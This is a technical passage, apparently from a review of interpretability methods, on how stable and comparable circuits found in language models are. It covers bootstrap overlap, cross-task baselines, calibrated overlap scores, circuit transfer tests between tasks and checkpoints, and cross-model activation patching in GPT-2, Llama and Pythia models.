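Méloux and colleagues measured the resulting disagreement with the bootstrap. They drew 100 new sets of prompts from an original set, each the same size as the original. They sampled with replacement, so some prompts appeared several times in a new set and others not at all. They then ran EAP-IG on each set and averaged the Jaccard index over all pairs of circuits. They also repeated the search on newly generated prompt sets and on reworded prompts. They tested GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and Meta's instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B.

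The table gives the average Jaccard indices. The circuit sizes come from single runs in a different experiment in the paper, so they are only approximate. The error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's, averaged over the bootstrap circuits. The paper's tables have no entry for GPT-2 small on the task with years.

| Task | Model | Edges | Bootstrap | New prompts | Reworded prompts | Error |
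|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years | Llama-3.2-1B | 21 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Years | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 16 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.21 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B | 7 | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 7 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 20 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Subject-verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 26 | 0.66 | 0.80 | – | 0.80 |
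| Subject-verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 25 | 0.69 | 0.77 | – | 0.75 |
| Subject-verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | 0.08 |

The eight bootstrap values average 0.56. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if it averages at least 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples. Only GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement reaches 0.8, and its circuit has a single edge. A one-edge circuit can only match perfectly or not at all, so its score of 1.00 isn't comparable with the others. Among circuits with more than one edge, a fixed threshold is much stricter for small circuits than for large ones, since swapping one edge in a seven-edge circuit lowers its score to 0.75.

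Circuit size also complicates the paper's conclusion that circuits are less stable in the larger models. On IOI, the bootstrap overlap is 0.67 in GPT-2 small and 0.39 in Llama-3.2-1B. If all circuits had the sizes in the table, two GPT-2 circuits would share about 16 of 20 edges and two Llama circuits about 4 of 7, so about four edges would change in GPT-2 small and only three in Llama. Circuit size could also help explain why Tigges and colleagues found the opposite trend in Pythia.

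More seriously, some of these subgraphs hardly count as circuits. The Llama circuits for IOI and subject-verb agreement disagree with the full model on 66% to 80% of prompts, so their instability may be weak evidence about circuits that do reproduce a model's behaviour. But circuits with low error can also be unstable. The Llama circuits for the years task have much lower errors and overlap by only 0.33 to 0.42.

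The gap in overlap between the bootstrap and the new prompt sets is hard to explain, because in theory a bootstrap sample should vary about as much as a new sample of the same size. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts than the individual edges are to sampling noise. But the circuits' error on IOI in Llama-3.2-1B also falls from 0.66 with the bootstrap to 0.15 with new prompts. The two experiments probably differed in some other way, such as the number or kind of prompts. Until that difference is identified, it would be unwise to apply either 0.56 or 0.79 (the average for new prompts) to other studies as a typical rerun overlap.

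### How 464 edges can make so many different circuits

Search settings can also change which circuit is found. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, Méloux and colleagues compared two searches for the years circuit that both used EAP-IG. One summed the scores over prompts and replaced outside activations with averages. The other took the median score and used activations from corrupted prompts. The circuits had 28 and 10 edges and shared only three, for a Jaccard index of 0.086. In another experiment, they added random noise to GPT-2 small's token embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens at the start of the model, to corrupt its inputs. The circuit changed with the strength of the noise.

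They then varied everything at once on the years task in GPT-2 small, including the resampling, the scoring method and the pruning, and collected 330 circuits. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges, or 1.4%, appeared in any of them. The searches consistently excluded nearly the whole graph, but pairs of circuits still differed widely.

The two findings are compatible because small circuits can differ widely even when all their edges come from the same 464. Two circuits of 50 edges each, drawn at random from this pool, would share 5.4 edges on average and have a Jaccard index of 0.06. This overlap is about 70 times that of circuits drawn from the whole graph, but still very low.

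The real circuits agree more than that, because some edges are much more common than others. The most common edge, from the MLP block in layer 10 to the logits, appears in 91.5% of the circuits. But in the paper's list of frequencies, only four edges appear in more than 80% of circuits (seven according to a caption), and the fiftieth most common edge appears in 49%. An edge found in half of all circuits will be in both circuits of a random pair a quarter of the time, and in exactly one of them half of the time.

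If edge $e$ on this list appears in a fraction $f_e$ of the circuits, two circuits drawn at random share $\sum f_e^2$ edges on average and together contain an average of $\sum(2f_e-f_e^2)$ distinct edges. For the 50 most common edges, these sums are 18 and 41, which gives an overlap of 0.44. Including the other 414 edges, which are all rarer, would lower the overlap. Because the circuits come from searches with different settings, this figure indicates how much two research groups might disagree about the same model if each made its own reasonable choices, rather than how much reruns of the same search would overlap.

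Overlap within one model also depends on whether one counts edges or nodes. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports pairs of circuits for the same task in the same model, on IOI and several tests of grammar. The paired circuits share only 4% to 6% of their edges but 49% to 67% of their nodes. Most of the node overlap would be expected by chance. The two IOI circuits contain 68% and 73% of all nodes, so random node sets of the same sizes would have a Jaccard index of 0.54, compared with the observed 0.64. The method produces circuits in pairs, so these results show how different two circuits for one task can be, and two ordinary searches may well agree more.

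One remedy is to run several searches and keep only the edges that most of them return, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends after studying a copying task in five Pythia models. The researchers grouped tokens into four frequency bands and, for each model, ran three separate searches on prompts from each band and three more on a mixture. The circuits for rare and common tokens differed, but so did circuits from repeated searches within one band. Further tests gave no reliable evidence that the differences in structure reflected different computations.

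A majority vote over three searches works well for edges that are clearly in or out of the circuit. An edge with a 90% chance of appearing in any one search passes the vote 97% of the time, and one with a 20% chance passes 10% of the time. An edge with a 50% chance still passes only half the time, so deciding whether it belongs in the circuit would require more prompts.

### The number of prompts

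Image models provide the most direct evidence on sample size. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) searched two vision transformers, which process patches of an image much as language models process tokens, for circuits that each recognise one class of object, such as a church or a golf ball. They made corrupted images by cutting out the object and filling the gap with plausible background. They ran 20 searches per class with 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 images each, and the circuits from different searches overlapped more with each increase in sample size. Even with 128 images, circuits for the same class had a Jaccard index of only about 0.6 to 0.8.

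Even so, much of each circuit was stable. Over a third of the edges (34.5%) appeared in at least 90% of the searches for their class. Edges that start at attention heads were the least stable, which makes it harder to follow particular heads over training. The search removes edges one at a time, and Żukowska and colleagues suggest that small early differences lead to larger ones later because each removal changes the network in which the next edge is tested.

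In their study of Pythia checkpoints, Tigges and colleagues used 70 prompts each for IOI and pronouns, and 200 for each of the other two tasks. They explain that larger IOI datasets did not give significantly better results and that 70 examples fitted more easily into GPU memory. But a sample that is large enough to find a working circuit can still be too small for repeated searches to find the same one. Their main text does not report how much the circuits from repeated searches at a single checkpoint overlap, so one can't tell how much of the fluctuation in their curves comes from the choice of prompts.

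The results from vision models cannot fill this gap. A sample size of 70 falls between 64 and 128, but IOI prompts come from a few sentence templates and probably vary less than photographs of churches, and the two studies used different search methods. Checking would take little compute, at least for EAP-IG. One could search each of a few Pythia checkpoints with several sets of 70 prompts, then with sets of 280, and see whether the overlap rises. In theory, the standard errors would halve.

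As the number of prompts grows, a search with fixed settings will settle on one circuit, apart from near-ties, but that circuit may not be the right one. EAP's errors are partly systematic, so even with unlimited prompts it could return the same circuit every time, and that circuit could still differ from the one found by a search that uses exact effects.

### Circuits for different tasks

The overlap between circuits found in repeated runs on the same model gives a realistic upper limit for the overlap score. The overlap between that model's circuits for different tasks gives a lower baseline, which can be surprisingly high.

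*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared the circuit for IOI with the circuit for a task in which the model names the colour of an object. In GPT-2 medium, the two circuits had 78% of their attention heads in common. The overlap was less consistent in larger models, where the tasks shared five of the ten most important heads in GPT-2 large and none in GPT-2 XL. Merullo et al. warn that such similarity is hard to quantify exactly, because the criteria for including a component are not well defined. *Circuit Compositions* (Mondorf, Wold and Plank, 2024) compared circuits for operations on strings and found Jaccard indices of 0.20 to 0.30 for most pairs. Circuits for the similar operations of reversing, swapping and shifting overlapped more, at 0.36 to 0.42.

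Two tasks may share components because they use the same algorithm, or because the model needs those components for almost anything. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this on six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, IOI and multiple-choice science questions, in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the top 10% of components (heads and MLP blocks) by EAP-IG score. They defined a task's circuit as the components selected for at least half of the prompts. They repeated the analysis with individual MLP neurons instead of components.

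In the two Gemma 2 models, the component circuits for any two tasks had a Jaccard index between 0.62 and 1.00. The circuits for IOI and Boolean logic were identical. Two random circuits with 10% of the components each would score only about 0.05, but the scores in these models are still nearly useless for telling tasks apart because circuits for different tasks overlap so much.

This is because the search filled its quota of about 24 components almost entirely with MLP blocks, which make up 26 of Gemma 2 2B's 234 components. Practically any task would produce such a circuit. If two circuits each contain 22 of the 26 blocks, they must share at least 18, which gives a Jaccard index of at least 0.69 if neither has any heads.

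Averaged over the five models, circuits for different tasks overlapped by 0.56. Li and Subramani also searched for circuits with a second method, relevance patching, which changes how the gradients are calculated. For the same task, the two methods' circuits overlapped by only 0.23, so changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. Disabling a task's EAP-IG circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit did.

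Neuron circuits were much more specific to their tasks. Different tasks' circuits overlapped by at most 0.19, except for the easy and hard versions of the science questions, which overlapped by 0.35 to 0.56. Disabling a task's own neuron circuit lowered performance by 29 percentage points more than disabling another task's. But neuron circuits also varied far more between prompts for the same task. With EAP-IG, the shared task circuit typically covered 89% of a single prompt's component circuit but only 4% of its neuron circuit. Circuits of sparse autoencoder features, which the paper tested in Gemma 2 2B, behaved much like neuron circuits. Choosing finer units therefore lowers the cross-task overlap but can also lower the rerun overlap, and a comparison of checkpoints needs a gap between the two.

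### Calibrating an overlap score

One can combine the two kinds of control in a single number. If $O$ is the overlap between two checkpoints, $R$ the rerun overlap and $B$ a baseline for unrelated circuits, the calibrated overlap is

$$K=\frac{O-B}{R-B}.$$

It is 0 when the checkpoints agree no better than the baseline and 1 when they agree as well as repeated searches of one model do.

In an invented example, two checkpoints' circuits overlap by 0.45, circuits from repeated searches of one checkpoint overlap by 0.50, and random circuits of the same sizes would overlap by 0.03. With chance as the baseline, the rescaled overlap is (0.45 − 0.03)/(0.50 − 0.03), or about 0.89. If the baseline is instead the overlap between circuits for two different tasks, say 0.36, the rescaled overlap is (0.45 − 0.36)/(0.50 − 0.36), or about 0.64.

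Both numbers are correct, but they use different baselines. The first compares the checkpoints with random sets of edges, and it shows that the raw score of 0.45 is close to the best this search could have produced, even though it looks like a major change. The second measures how much of the agreement specific to this task remains. It is lower because much of the raw overlap comes from edges that the model also uses for the other task. The cross-task baseline is usually more relevant to a claim that a particular circuit persists through training.

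The cross-task version is also more sensitive to errors in the measured overlap, because its denominator is smaller. If the checkpoint overlap in the example is uncertain by 0.03 in either direction, the result ranges from 0.83 to 0.96 with the chance baseline and from 0.43 to 0.86 with the cross-task baseline. When different tasks overlap as much as reruns do, as could easily happen with the component circuits in Gemma 2, the denominator is zero and the formula can't be used. The circuits are then not specific enough to their tasks for the comparison. The result also depends on which other task is chosen, since a closely related one gives a much higher baseline than an unrelated one.

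A poor search can inflate the calibrated score. If a search is so noisy that reruns overlap by only 0.10, two checkpoints with an overlap of 0.10 get a perfect score, which means only that the search could not detect a difference. The raw values of $O$, $R$ and $B$ should therefore appear next to the ratio. The ratio is also not the share of the circuit that survived, since it depends on the overlap measure. If all circuits have the same size, switching from the Jaccard index to containment changes the scores for the same invented data from 0.89 and 0.64 to 0.92 and 0.67.

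The choice of prompts also affects overlap. EAP-IG has no randomness of its own, so searching an unchanged model twice with the same prompts should return the same circuit. If a study uses the same prompt set for every checkpoint, its circuits share the quirks of that set and will tend to overlap more than circuits from different sets. Dividing that overlap by the overlap between reruns on different prompt sets would inflate the result, possibly above 1. It would be fairer to draw several prompt sets, search both checkpoints with each, and compare only circuits from different sets, both within and between checkpoints.

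Rerun overlap may also change during training, so a value from the final checkpoint may not be right for earlier ones. Li and Subramani followed OLMo-2-1B, an open model with public checkpoints, through about 4 trillion tokens of training. They measured the share of a single prompt's circuit made up of components that appear in the circuits for at least 95% of prompts. In the first 32 billion tokens, this share was between 44% and 67%, depending on the task. From about 400 billion tokens to the end of the main training phase, it was 19% to 26% for IOI and lower for the other tasks. This share differs from rerun overlap, but circuits that vary more between prompts will usually vary more between samples of prompts too. If the same is true of Pythia, a fall in overlap between checkpoints could come entirely from noisier searches, so one would need to measure rerun overlap at both checkpoints.

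## Testing whether one circuit can do the other's work

Overlap scores count the parts two circuits share, without running the model. A more direct comparison is to make one circuit do the other's job and measure how well the model still performs. The result often differs from what the overlap score would suggest.

In 2024, Hanna and colleagues used EAP to search for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. The smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the nodes in the hand-found circuit had a faithfulness of 0%. For the task of completing a range of years, the circuit that met the same criterion had a faithfulness of only 51%.

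### How a nearly complete circuit can fail

The hand-found IOI circuit lists only attention heads, so covering 90% of it gives no evidence about the MLP blocks. It also gives little evidence about connections, because a node counts as covered even if the circuit includes only one or two of its edges.

Faithfulness depends on the signals those edges carry. If a node is missing an essential incoming edge, it receives the corrupted signal instead, and its output is wrong on every outgoing edge, including those in the circuit.

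In GPT-2 small, the edge from the input to the first MLP block is an example of this, because many later components use that block's output. On subject-verb agreement, with circuits of about 250 edges, the EAP circuit overlapped more with the circuit from exact patching than the EAP-IG circuit did, in both nodes and edges, but it was much less faithful. Hanna and colleagues think this is probably because it lacked the edge from the input to the first MLP block. Two 250-edge circuits that differ only in one replaced edge have a Jaccard index of 0.99, whether the replacement has no effect or stops the circuit from working.

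### The transfer test

Suppose that a search returns circuit $C_A$ for one kind of prompt and circuit $C_B$ for another. The transfer test then has five steps:

1. Take new prompts of the second kind, $D_B$, along with their corrupted versions.
2. Run the model on them with only the edges of $C_B$ intact, and calculate the faithfulness. This is the native score.
3. Do the same with only the edges of $C_A$ intact, which gives the transferred score.
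4. Subtract the transferred score from the native one, and check whether the shortfall is larger than the noise in the scores.
5. Repeat the test in the other direction, with prompts of the first kind.

The shortfall in step 4 is

$$\Delta_{A\to B}=f(C_B,D_B)-f(C_A,D_B),$$

where $f$ is faithfulness. Both terms use the same prompts, so a task that is simply harder for the model does not by itself produce a shortfall.

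Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, give a rule for deciding when a shortfall means that a transfer has failed. For each condition, they resample the test prompts twice, calculate the native score on each sample, and record the difference between the two scores. They repeat this 2,000 times and take the 95th percentile of the differences as that condition's noise floor. A transfer fails if the shortfall exceeds the larger of the two conditions' floors. This rule accounts for the choice of test prompts but not for the search, which might have returned a better or worse circuit from a different sample. Transferring circuits between repeated searches on the same condition would account for both.

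The test should be run in both directions because the result can depend on which circuit is tested on the other's task. Hanna and colleagues compared the circuit for naming a capital's country with the circuit for naming a word's category, such as "gems" for "diamonds". The nodes of the two circuits have a Jaccard index of 0.58. The category circuit achieved 61% of the capital circuit's faithfulness on the capitals task, but the capital circuit achieved only 20% of the category circuit's faithfulness on the category task. The category circuit is much larger, which probably helps it perform other tasks. A symmetric overlap score, such as the Jaccard index, cannot show this difference. Hanna and colleagues also tried an asymmetric score, the share of one circuit's nodes or edges that the other contains, but it overestimated how well several pairs would transfer.

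Across all pairs of the nine tasks, node overlap and transfer had a correlation of 0.86. Much of that correlation comes from the extremes, because circuits with almost no overlap rarely transfer and nearly identical ones nearly always do. Circuits from two checkpoints will often overlap only partially, and in that range overlap is a poor predictor of transfer.

### 75 circuits for one copying task

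*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou and colleagues' study of rare and common tokens in five Pythia models, uses the test most thoroughly. Each prompt contains five random tokens, a target token, ten distractors, and then the first five tokens again, after which the model has to produce the target. All the tokens in a prompt come from one of the four frequency bands, with word length matched between bands, so the copying rule stays the same while the tokens change.

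The searches used ACDC, which removes an edge if corrupting it changes the model's output distribution by less than a threshold. They covered five conditions (the four bands and the mixture) and returned 75 circuits. The transfer columns in the table show the model's accuracy when it ran with a circuit from the two rarer bands on tokens from the two more common bands, and the reverse.

| Model | Jaccard, same band | Jaccard, different bands | Rare-token circuit on common tokens | Common-token circuit on rare tokens |
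|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.795 | 0.763 | 43% | 29% |
| Pythia-160m | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 86% |
| Pythia-410m | 0.446 | 0.430 | 97% | 92% |
| Pythia-1b | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 83% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.385 | 0.366 | 92% | 72% |

Circuits from the same band overlap more than circuits from different bands, but only by 0.013 to 0.032. These gaps are statistically reliable, so token frequency affects which edges the search keeps. In the four larger models, the circuits still work almost as well on other bands as on their own. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits average 88% accuracy on their own band and 86% on the others. Pythia-70m scores low throughout because the full model solves only 30% to 67% of the prompts.

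In Pythia-1.4b, common-token circuits reach only 72% on rare tokens, which is weaker than the averages suggest. By Rai and colleagues' rule, this would probably count as a failed transfer in one direction. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to size, because the rare-token circuits are larger (3.2% of the model's edges for the rarest band, against 2.5% for the most common). That explanation is plausible. When they repeated the study with subject-verb agreement, rare-token circuits were not consistently larger, and the asymmetry was reversed in four of the five models.

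They also tested the edges specific to each band by adding them to the edges found in all five conditions and measuring how much accuracy rose on that band and on the others. In Pythia-1.4b, accuracy rose by 0.756 on the band itself and by 0.733 on the others, while adding the same number of random edges raised it by 0.010. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the edges' own band.

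It is not entirely clear which edges this test added. The paper defines band-specific edges as those found in only one condition, and reports elsewhere that they contribute almost nothing. But in all five models, the gains match the difference between the common core and a full circuit to two decimal places. This suggests that the test added every edge outside the core, including those shared by two, three or four conditions. If so, the test measures again how well whole circuits transfer and does not isolate the edges unique to a band.

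Above 70 million parameters, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recover at least 99% of circuit performance. The edges found in all five conditions retain 67% of a full circuit's accuracy in Pythia-160m and only 14% in Pythia-1.4b. If a model can route the same information in several ways, each search may find enough routes to do the task, while the routes common to every search may not be enough. Someone who tested only the edges shared by circuits from many checkpoints could therefore wrongly conclude that the mechanism had changed, when the searches had only selected different edges.

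### Other evidence that the bands share a mechanism

Bayat Makou and colleagues also exchanged activations between bands. They ran the model on a prompt from one band, saved the residual stream at the last token, and inserted it into a run on a prompt from another band. In the models with more than 70 million parameters, the output switched to the first prompt's target at least 94% of the time. Exchanging activations within a band had the same success rate to within 0.004.

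These figures come from the layer where the exchange worked best, which was the last layer in Pythia-70m, 160m and 410m. By then the residual stream at the last token largely determines the output, however the model computed it. The exchange therefore shows that the model represents the answer in the same form for rare and common tokens, but not that it computes the answer in the same way. The result is more informative for Pythia-1b and 1.4b, where two more layers process the inserted activations.

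A negative result like this one is convincing only if the tests can detect a real difference. To check that they can, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. If a prompt began with one cue, the model had to find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy what followed it. If it began with the other, the model had to ignore the context and answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, disabling the attention heads above the first layer damaged only the copying rule, and disabling the MLP blocks there damaged only the memorised one.

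In those six models, circuits from repeated searches for one rule had a Jaccard index of 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules had an index of 0.21 and an accuracy of 58% on each other's prompts, where guessing between the two rules' answers would give 50%. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The tests can therefore detect two separate mechanisms, but these overlapped so little that the Jaccard index alone would have revealed them. The control does not show how the tests perform when two mechanisms share half their edges.

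In the main experiment, circuits still had a small accuracy advantage of 0.016 to 0.029 on their own band. Bayat Makou and colleagues consider this an artefact of how they corrupted the edges outside the circuit, because it disappeared when they set those edges' activations to zero. But zeroing also reduced the models with 410 million parameters or more to near-chance accuracy, which left almost nothing to compare. When they used average activations instead, the advantage was not significant, but in Pythia-1.4b the gain on other bands fell to 66% of the gain on the edges' own band. It is safer to conclude that the advantage is small than that it is an artefact.

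The study also can't rule out differences at a finer level. ACDC keeps or removes each edge at all token positions at once, so if rare and common tokens used the same edges at different positions, their circuits would look identical and transfer perfectly. A separate check found that the positions where the shared edges matter do differ slightly between bands. The test would also miss a head that carried different information for the two kinds of token, because it keeps or corrupts the head's whole output along an edge.

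### Keeping edges or keeping whole nodes

Transfer results also depend on which edges keep their clean activations when a circuit is tested. Edge-level evaluation keeps them only on the circuit's edges. Source-level evaluation keeps them on all of a node's outgoing edges if the circuit includes at least one of those edges. Bayat Makou and colleagues note that most circuit studies use the source-level version.

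Source-level evaluation can keep many more edges than the circuit contains. In the Pythia-1.4b graph, which has 80,581 edges, a head in the first layer has 392 outgoing edges, with one to each of the 16 heads and the MLP block in each of the 23 later layers, and one to the output. If a circuit contains one of these edges, source-level evaluation keeps the other 391 as well. A circuit could consist of just one edge from each of the 409 nodes with outgoing edges. It would contain 0.5% of the model's edges and might be useless, but its source-level faithfulness would be perfect because the test would run the full model.

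Bayat Makou and colleagues measured how source-level evaluation changed the accuracy of the strict core, the edges shared by all five conditions. Accuracy rose by 22 percentage points in Pythia-70m and by 85 points in Pythia-1.4b, from about 12% to about 97%. A reader who saw only the 97% figure would think the strict core was a nearly complete circuit.

This inflation makes circuits look more stable across checkpoints than they are. An early circuit that contains at least one edge from most of the important nodes will pass a source-level test later in training, even if the connections between those nodes have changed completely. Passing the source-level test supports the claim that the same heads and MLP blocks are involved, but a claim about connections needs the edge-level test.

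### Circuits with similar overlap that do not transfer

Rai and colleagues found that circuits often failed to transfer between variants of what researchers would normally call one task. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, the number of items or the kind of name, and used EAP-IG to search for a circuit for each variant. The models were GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and every circuit contained 5% of the model's edges. Of 136 pairs of variants, circuits transferred in both directions for 43, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for 7.

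One of the seven comes from entity binding, in which a prompt lists eight objects in lettered boxes and the model must name the contents of one box. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to recall the eighth object, the native circuit had a faithfulness of 93%, but the circuit for recalling the third object reached only 39%. When the task was to recall the third object, the eighth-object circuit fell only 12 points short of the native one, still above the noise floor of about 6 points. The two circuits have a Jaccard index of 0.46.

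The table compares this pair with others that have similar or lower overlap. The Pythia row shows average accuracy, and the other rows show faithfulness, which can exceed 100% if a circuit outperforms the full model.

| Model and prompts | Circuit transferred from | Jaccard | Native score | Transferred score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4b, copying | Another frequency band | 0.37 | 88% | 86% |
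| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, sums of three numbers | Sums of two numbers | 0.36 | 90% | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, eighth object | First object | 0.45 | 91% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, eighth object | Third object | 0.46 | 93% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, third object | Eighth object | 0.46 | 108% | 96% |

The two pairs with the lowest overlap transfer best. All of these overlap values are far above the chance level of 0.026. Over all 136 pairs, the median overlap was 0.54 for those that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for those that transferred in one and 0.45 for those that transferred in neither. Overlap did not distinguish pairs that transferred in both directions from those that transferred in only one.

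The rows are not fully comparable. Accuracy is more forgiving than faithfulness based on logit differences, because a circuit that halves the model's logit difference may still rank the right answer first. Some of the low overlap also comes from the circuit search, since even circuits found from two halves of the same variant's prompts had an overlap index of 0.58, well below 1.

A transfer can fail even when the model uses the same mechanism. The 5% limit might have excluded an edge that matters much more for the eighth object than for the third, just as EAP missed the edge to the first MLP block, and a larger circuit might transfer well. One could test for this by adding the native circuit's strongest missing edges to the transferred circuit one at a time. If two or three of them restored the score, the mechanisms would probably be closely related.

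A successful transfer also doesn't prove that there is only one mechanism. Rai and colleagues searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using an equal mixture of addition and entity-binding prompts. It had a faithfulness of 92% on addition and 70% on entity binding. But the circuit found on addition alone scored −17% on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit scored only 12% on addition. About 28% of the mixed circuit's edges came from both separate circuits, 15% from the addition circuit only and 55% from the entity-binding circuit only. The mixed circuit apparently contained two mechanisms side by side, so a large circuit can pass a transfer test just because it includes what the other task needs.

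The native circuit's own score also matters, because when it is low, almost any reasonable circuit will transfer to the same prompts. On passive-voice IOI prompts in GPT-2 small, for example, the native circuit had a faithfulness of 52%, whereas a circuit found on active-voice prompts scored 85%.

### Running one checkpoint with another's circuit

The same test works for two checkpoints of one training run, because they share component labels. If $C_s$ is the circuit found at checkpoint $s$, one loads the weights of a later checkpoint $t$, keeps only the edges of $C_s$ intact, and calculates the faithfulness $f_t(C_s)$ on the same prompts. One then compares this with $f_t(C_t)$, the faithfulness of the later checkpoint's own circuit. The full model's clean and corrupted scores must come from checkpoint $t$, and so must the corrupted activations, since activations from $s$ could be unlike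 any that the later model produces.

Ou and colleagues ran a test of this kind by applying edge sets from four stages of continual pretraining to each checkpoint of GPT-2 small. One could also test each checkpoint's circuit at every other checkpoint. This would show whether an early circuit stops working gradually or suddenly, and whether late circuits already work at early checkpoints.

Faithfulness scores are unreliable before the model has learned the task, because the full model then scores nearly the same on clean and corrupted prompts, which makes the denominator of the formula close to zero. Rai and colleagues had this problem with one entity-binding variant in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which they had to exclude because its noise floor was about 122 percentage points. Early checkpoints should therefore be reported with unnormalised scores or left out of the grid.

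A failure on this test shows that the work has moved to other components or connections, but not that the algorithm has changed. For example, a circuit found in Pythia-160m before head (4,6) stopped being a name mover would include that head and might omit the heads that took over its work. That circuit would probably do badly at later checkpoints, even if the model still solved the task by the same steps.

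In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) ran this test before and after fine-tuning. Their task resembles entity binding, with seven objects in seven boxes. They found a circuit of 72 attention heads in Llama-7B and used the same heads, without adjustment, in three models fine-tuned from it. They measured faithfulness as the circuit's accuracy divided by the full model's.

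| Model | Fine-tuned on | Full model's accuracy | Circuit's accuracy | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Random circuits of the same size had an accuracy of at most 0.01. In the two arithmetic models, the old circuit outperformed the original full model. Fine-tuning had improved the components that already performed the task.

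Separate searches in the arithmetic models returned circuits of 175 heads that approximately included the original 72. The Jaccard index can't exceed 72/175, or 0.41, so the circuits look quite different by that measure, although the old one still recovers 88% or 89% of the performance. Prakash and colleagues replaced only the outputs of heads outside the circuit and left all MLP blocks and connections between the selected heads intact. The scores are good evidence that the same heads remain important, but they may overstate how many of the connections survived.

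### Patching activations between models

An edge mask tests whether the same components are enough, but each model uses its own activations. Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model activation patching to test whether one model can use what another has computed. They run the fine-tuned model on a prompt and save a component's output. They then run the original model on the same prompt, replace the same component's output with the saved one, and measure the change in accuracy. As *Weight Patching* (2026) points out, ordinary activation patching contrasts two inputs within one model, whereas this method contrasts two models on the same input.

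Patching the heads that fetch the final answer raised Llama-7B's performance to the level of the arithmetic models. Patching the heads that pass along the position of the right object also helped considerably. Llama-7B could evidently use the fine-tuned models' activations, even though fine-tuning could have changed the directions in which the heads write.

The result for the answer-fetching heads is weaker evidence of where the improvement arose. Their output contains the object to be named, so patching it into Llama-7B gives that model the fine-tuned model's answer, including the benefit of every improvement in earlier layers. The position heads come earlier, and Llama-7B still has to use their output to find the object, so the effect of patching them is better evidence that the two models share a working intermediate step.

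Several studies have since applied the technique to fine-tuned models. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) patched activations from a fine-tuned model into its base model at layer 18. Replacing only the coordinates in the Fourier planes, where periodic quantities lie on circles, raised accuracy from 36.3% to just 37.3%. Replacing the 16 directions in which the two models differed most recovered 91% to 94% of the fine-tuned model's performance. Even at the same layer, whether two models appear interchangeable can depend on which part of the activation is replaced.

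*Represented but misread* (2026) patched activations in both directions between the base and fine-tuned versions of two language models, OLMo 2 and Apertus, as they processed a text and an instruction. In OLMo 2, patching at the tokens after the text carried over the difference between the versions from layer 12 on, while patching at the text's own tokens did not carry it over at any of the 12 layers tested. This suggests that fine-tuning changed how the model reads out the text rather than how it represents it.

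The same experiments revealed a problem with the method. The patched model is a combination that was never trained, and it can behave unlike either of the original models. In Apertus, patching fine-tuned activations into the base model at layer 12 produced a score of −0.48, although the fine-tuned model itself scored only −0.04.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) controls for the disruption caused by moving activations between checkpoints. It tests whether two checkpoints from post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, represent the carried digit differently when doing addition. The layers below a chosen boundary act as the writer and those above it as the reader, so two checkpoints give four writer-reader combinations. For each one, the researchers first transfer activations from the same problem,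 so any disruption must come from crossing between checkpoints. They then measure the effect of patching in activations from a different problem relative to this baseline.

They found no sign that the representation of the carry had changed. But the patch favoured the predicted digit in only 42.2% of cases at either checkpoint, and it never produced the complete predicted answer. If patching can't reliably move the carry even within one checkpoint, seeing no difference between two checkpoints is weak evidence that the representation stayed the same. The carry may be spread over more tokens or layers than the patch covered.

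All of these comparisons involve a model before and after fine-tuning, or two stages of post-training. Checkpoints from early and late pretraining probably differ more, and a patch between them can fail either because the component computes something else or because it computes the same thing in directions that the other model no longer uses. The same-problem control helps to distinguish these cases. If activations from the same prompt also disrupt the receiving model, a failed patch is weak evidence that the component computes something else.

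### Models of different width

Neither test can be applied directly to models of different sizes. An edge mask requires matched components, as an overlap score does. Activation patching has the further problem that the vectors differ in length. Components of Pythia-160m write vectors of 768 numbers to the residual stream, while those of Pythia-2.8b take vectors of 2,560.

Patching activations from one model into another can fail even when their residual streams have the same width. Pythia-1b and Pythia-1.4b match in width, but separate training runs gave their residual streams different coordinates, so a patch between them would most likely fail even if both models used the same algorithm.

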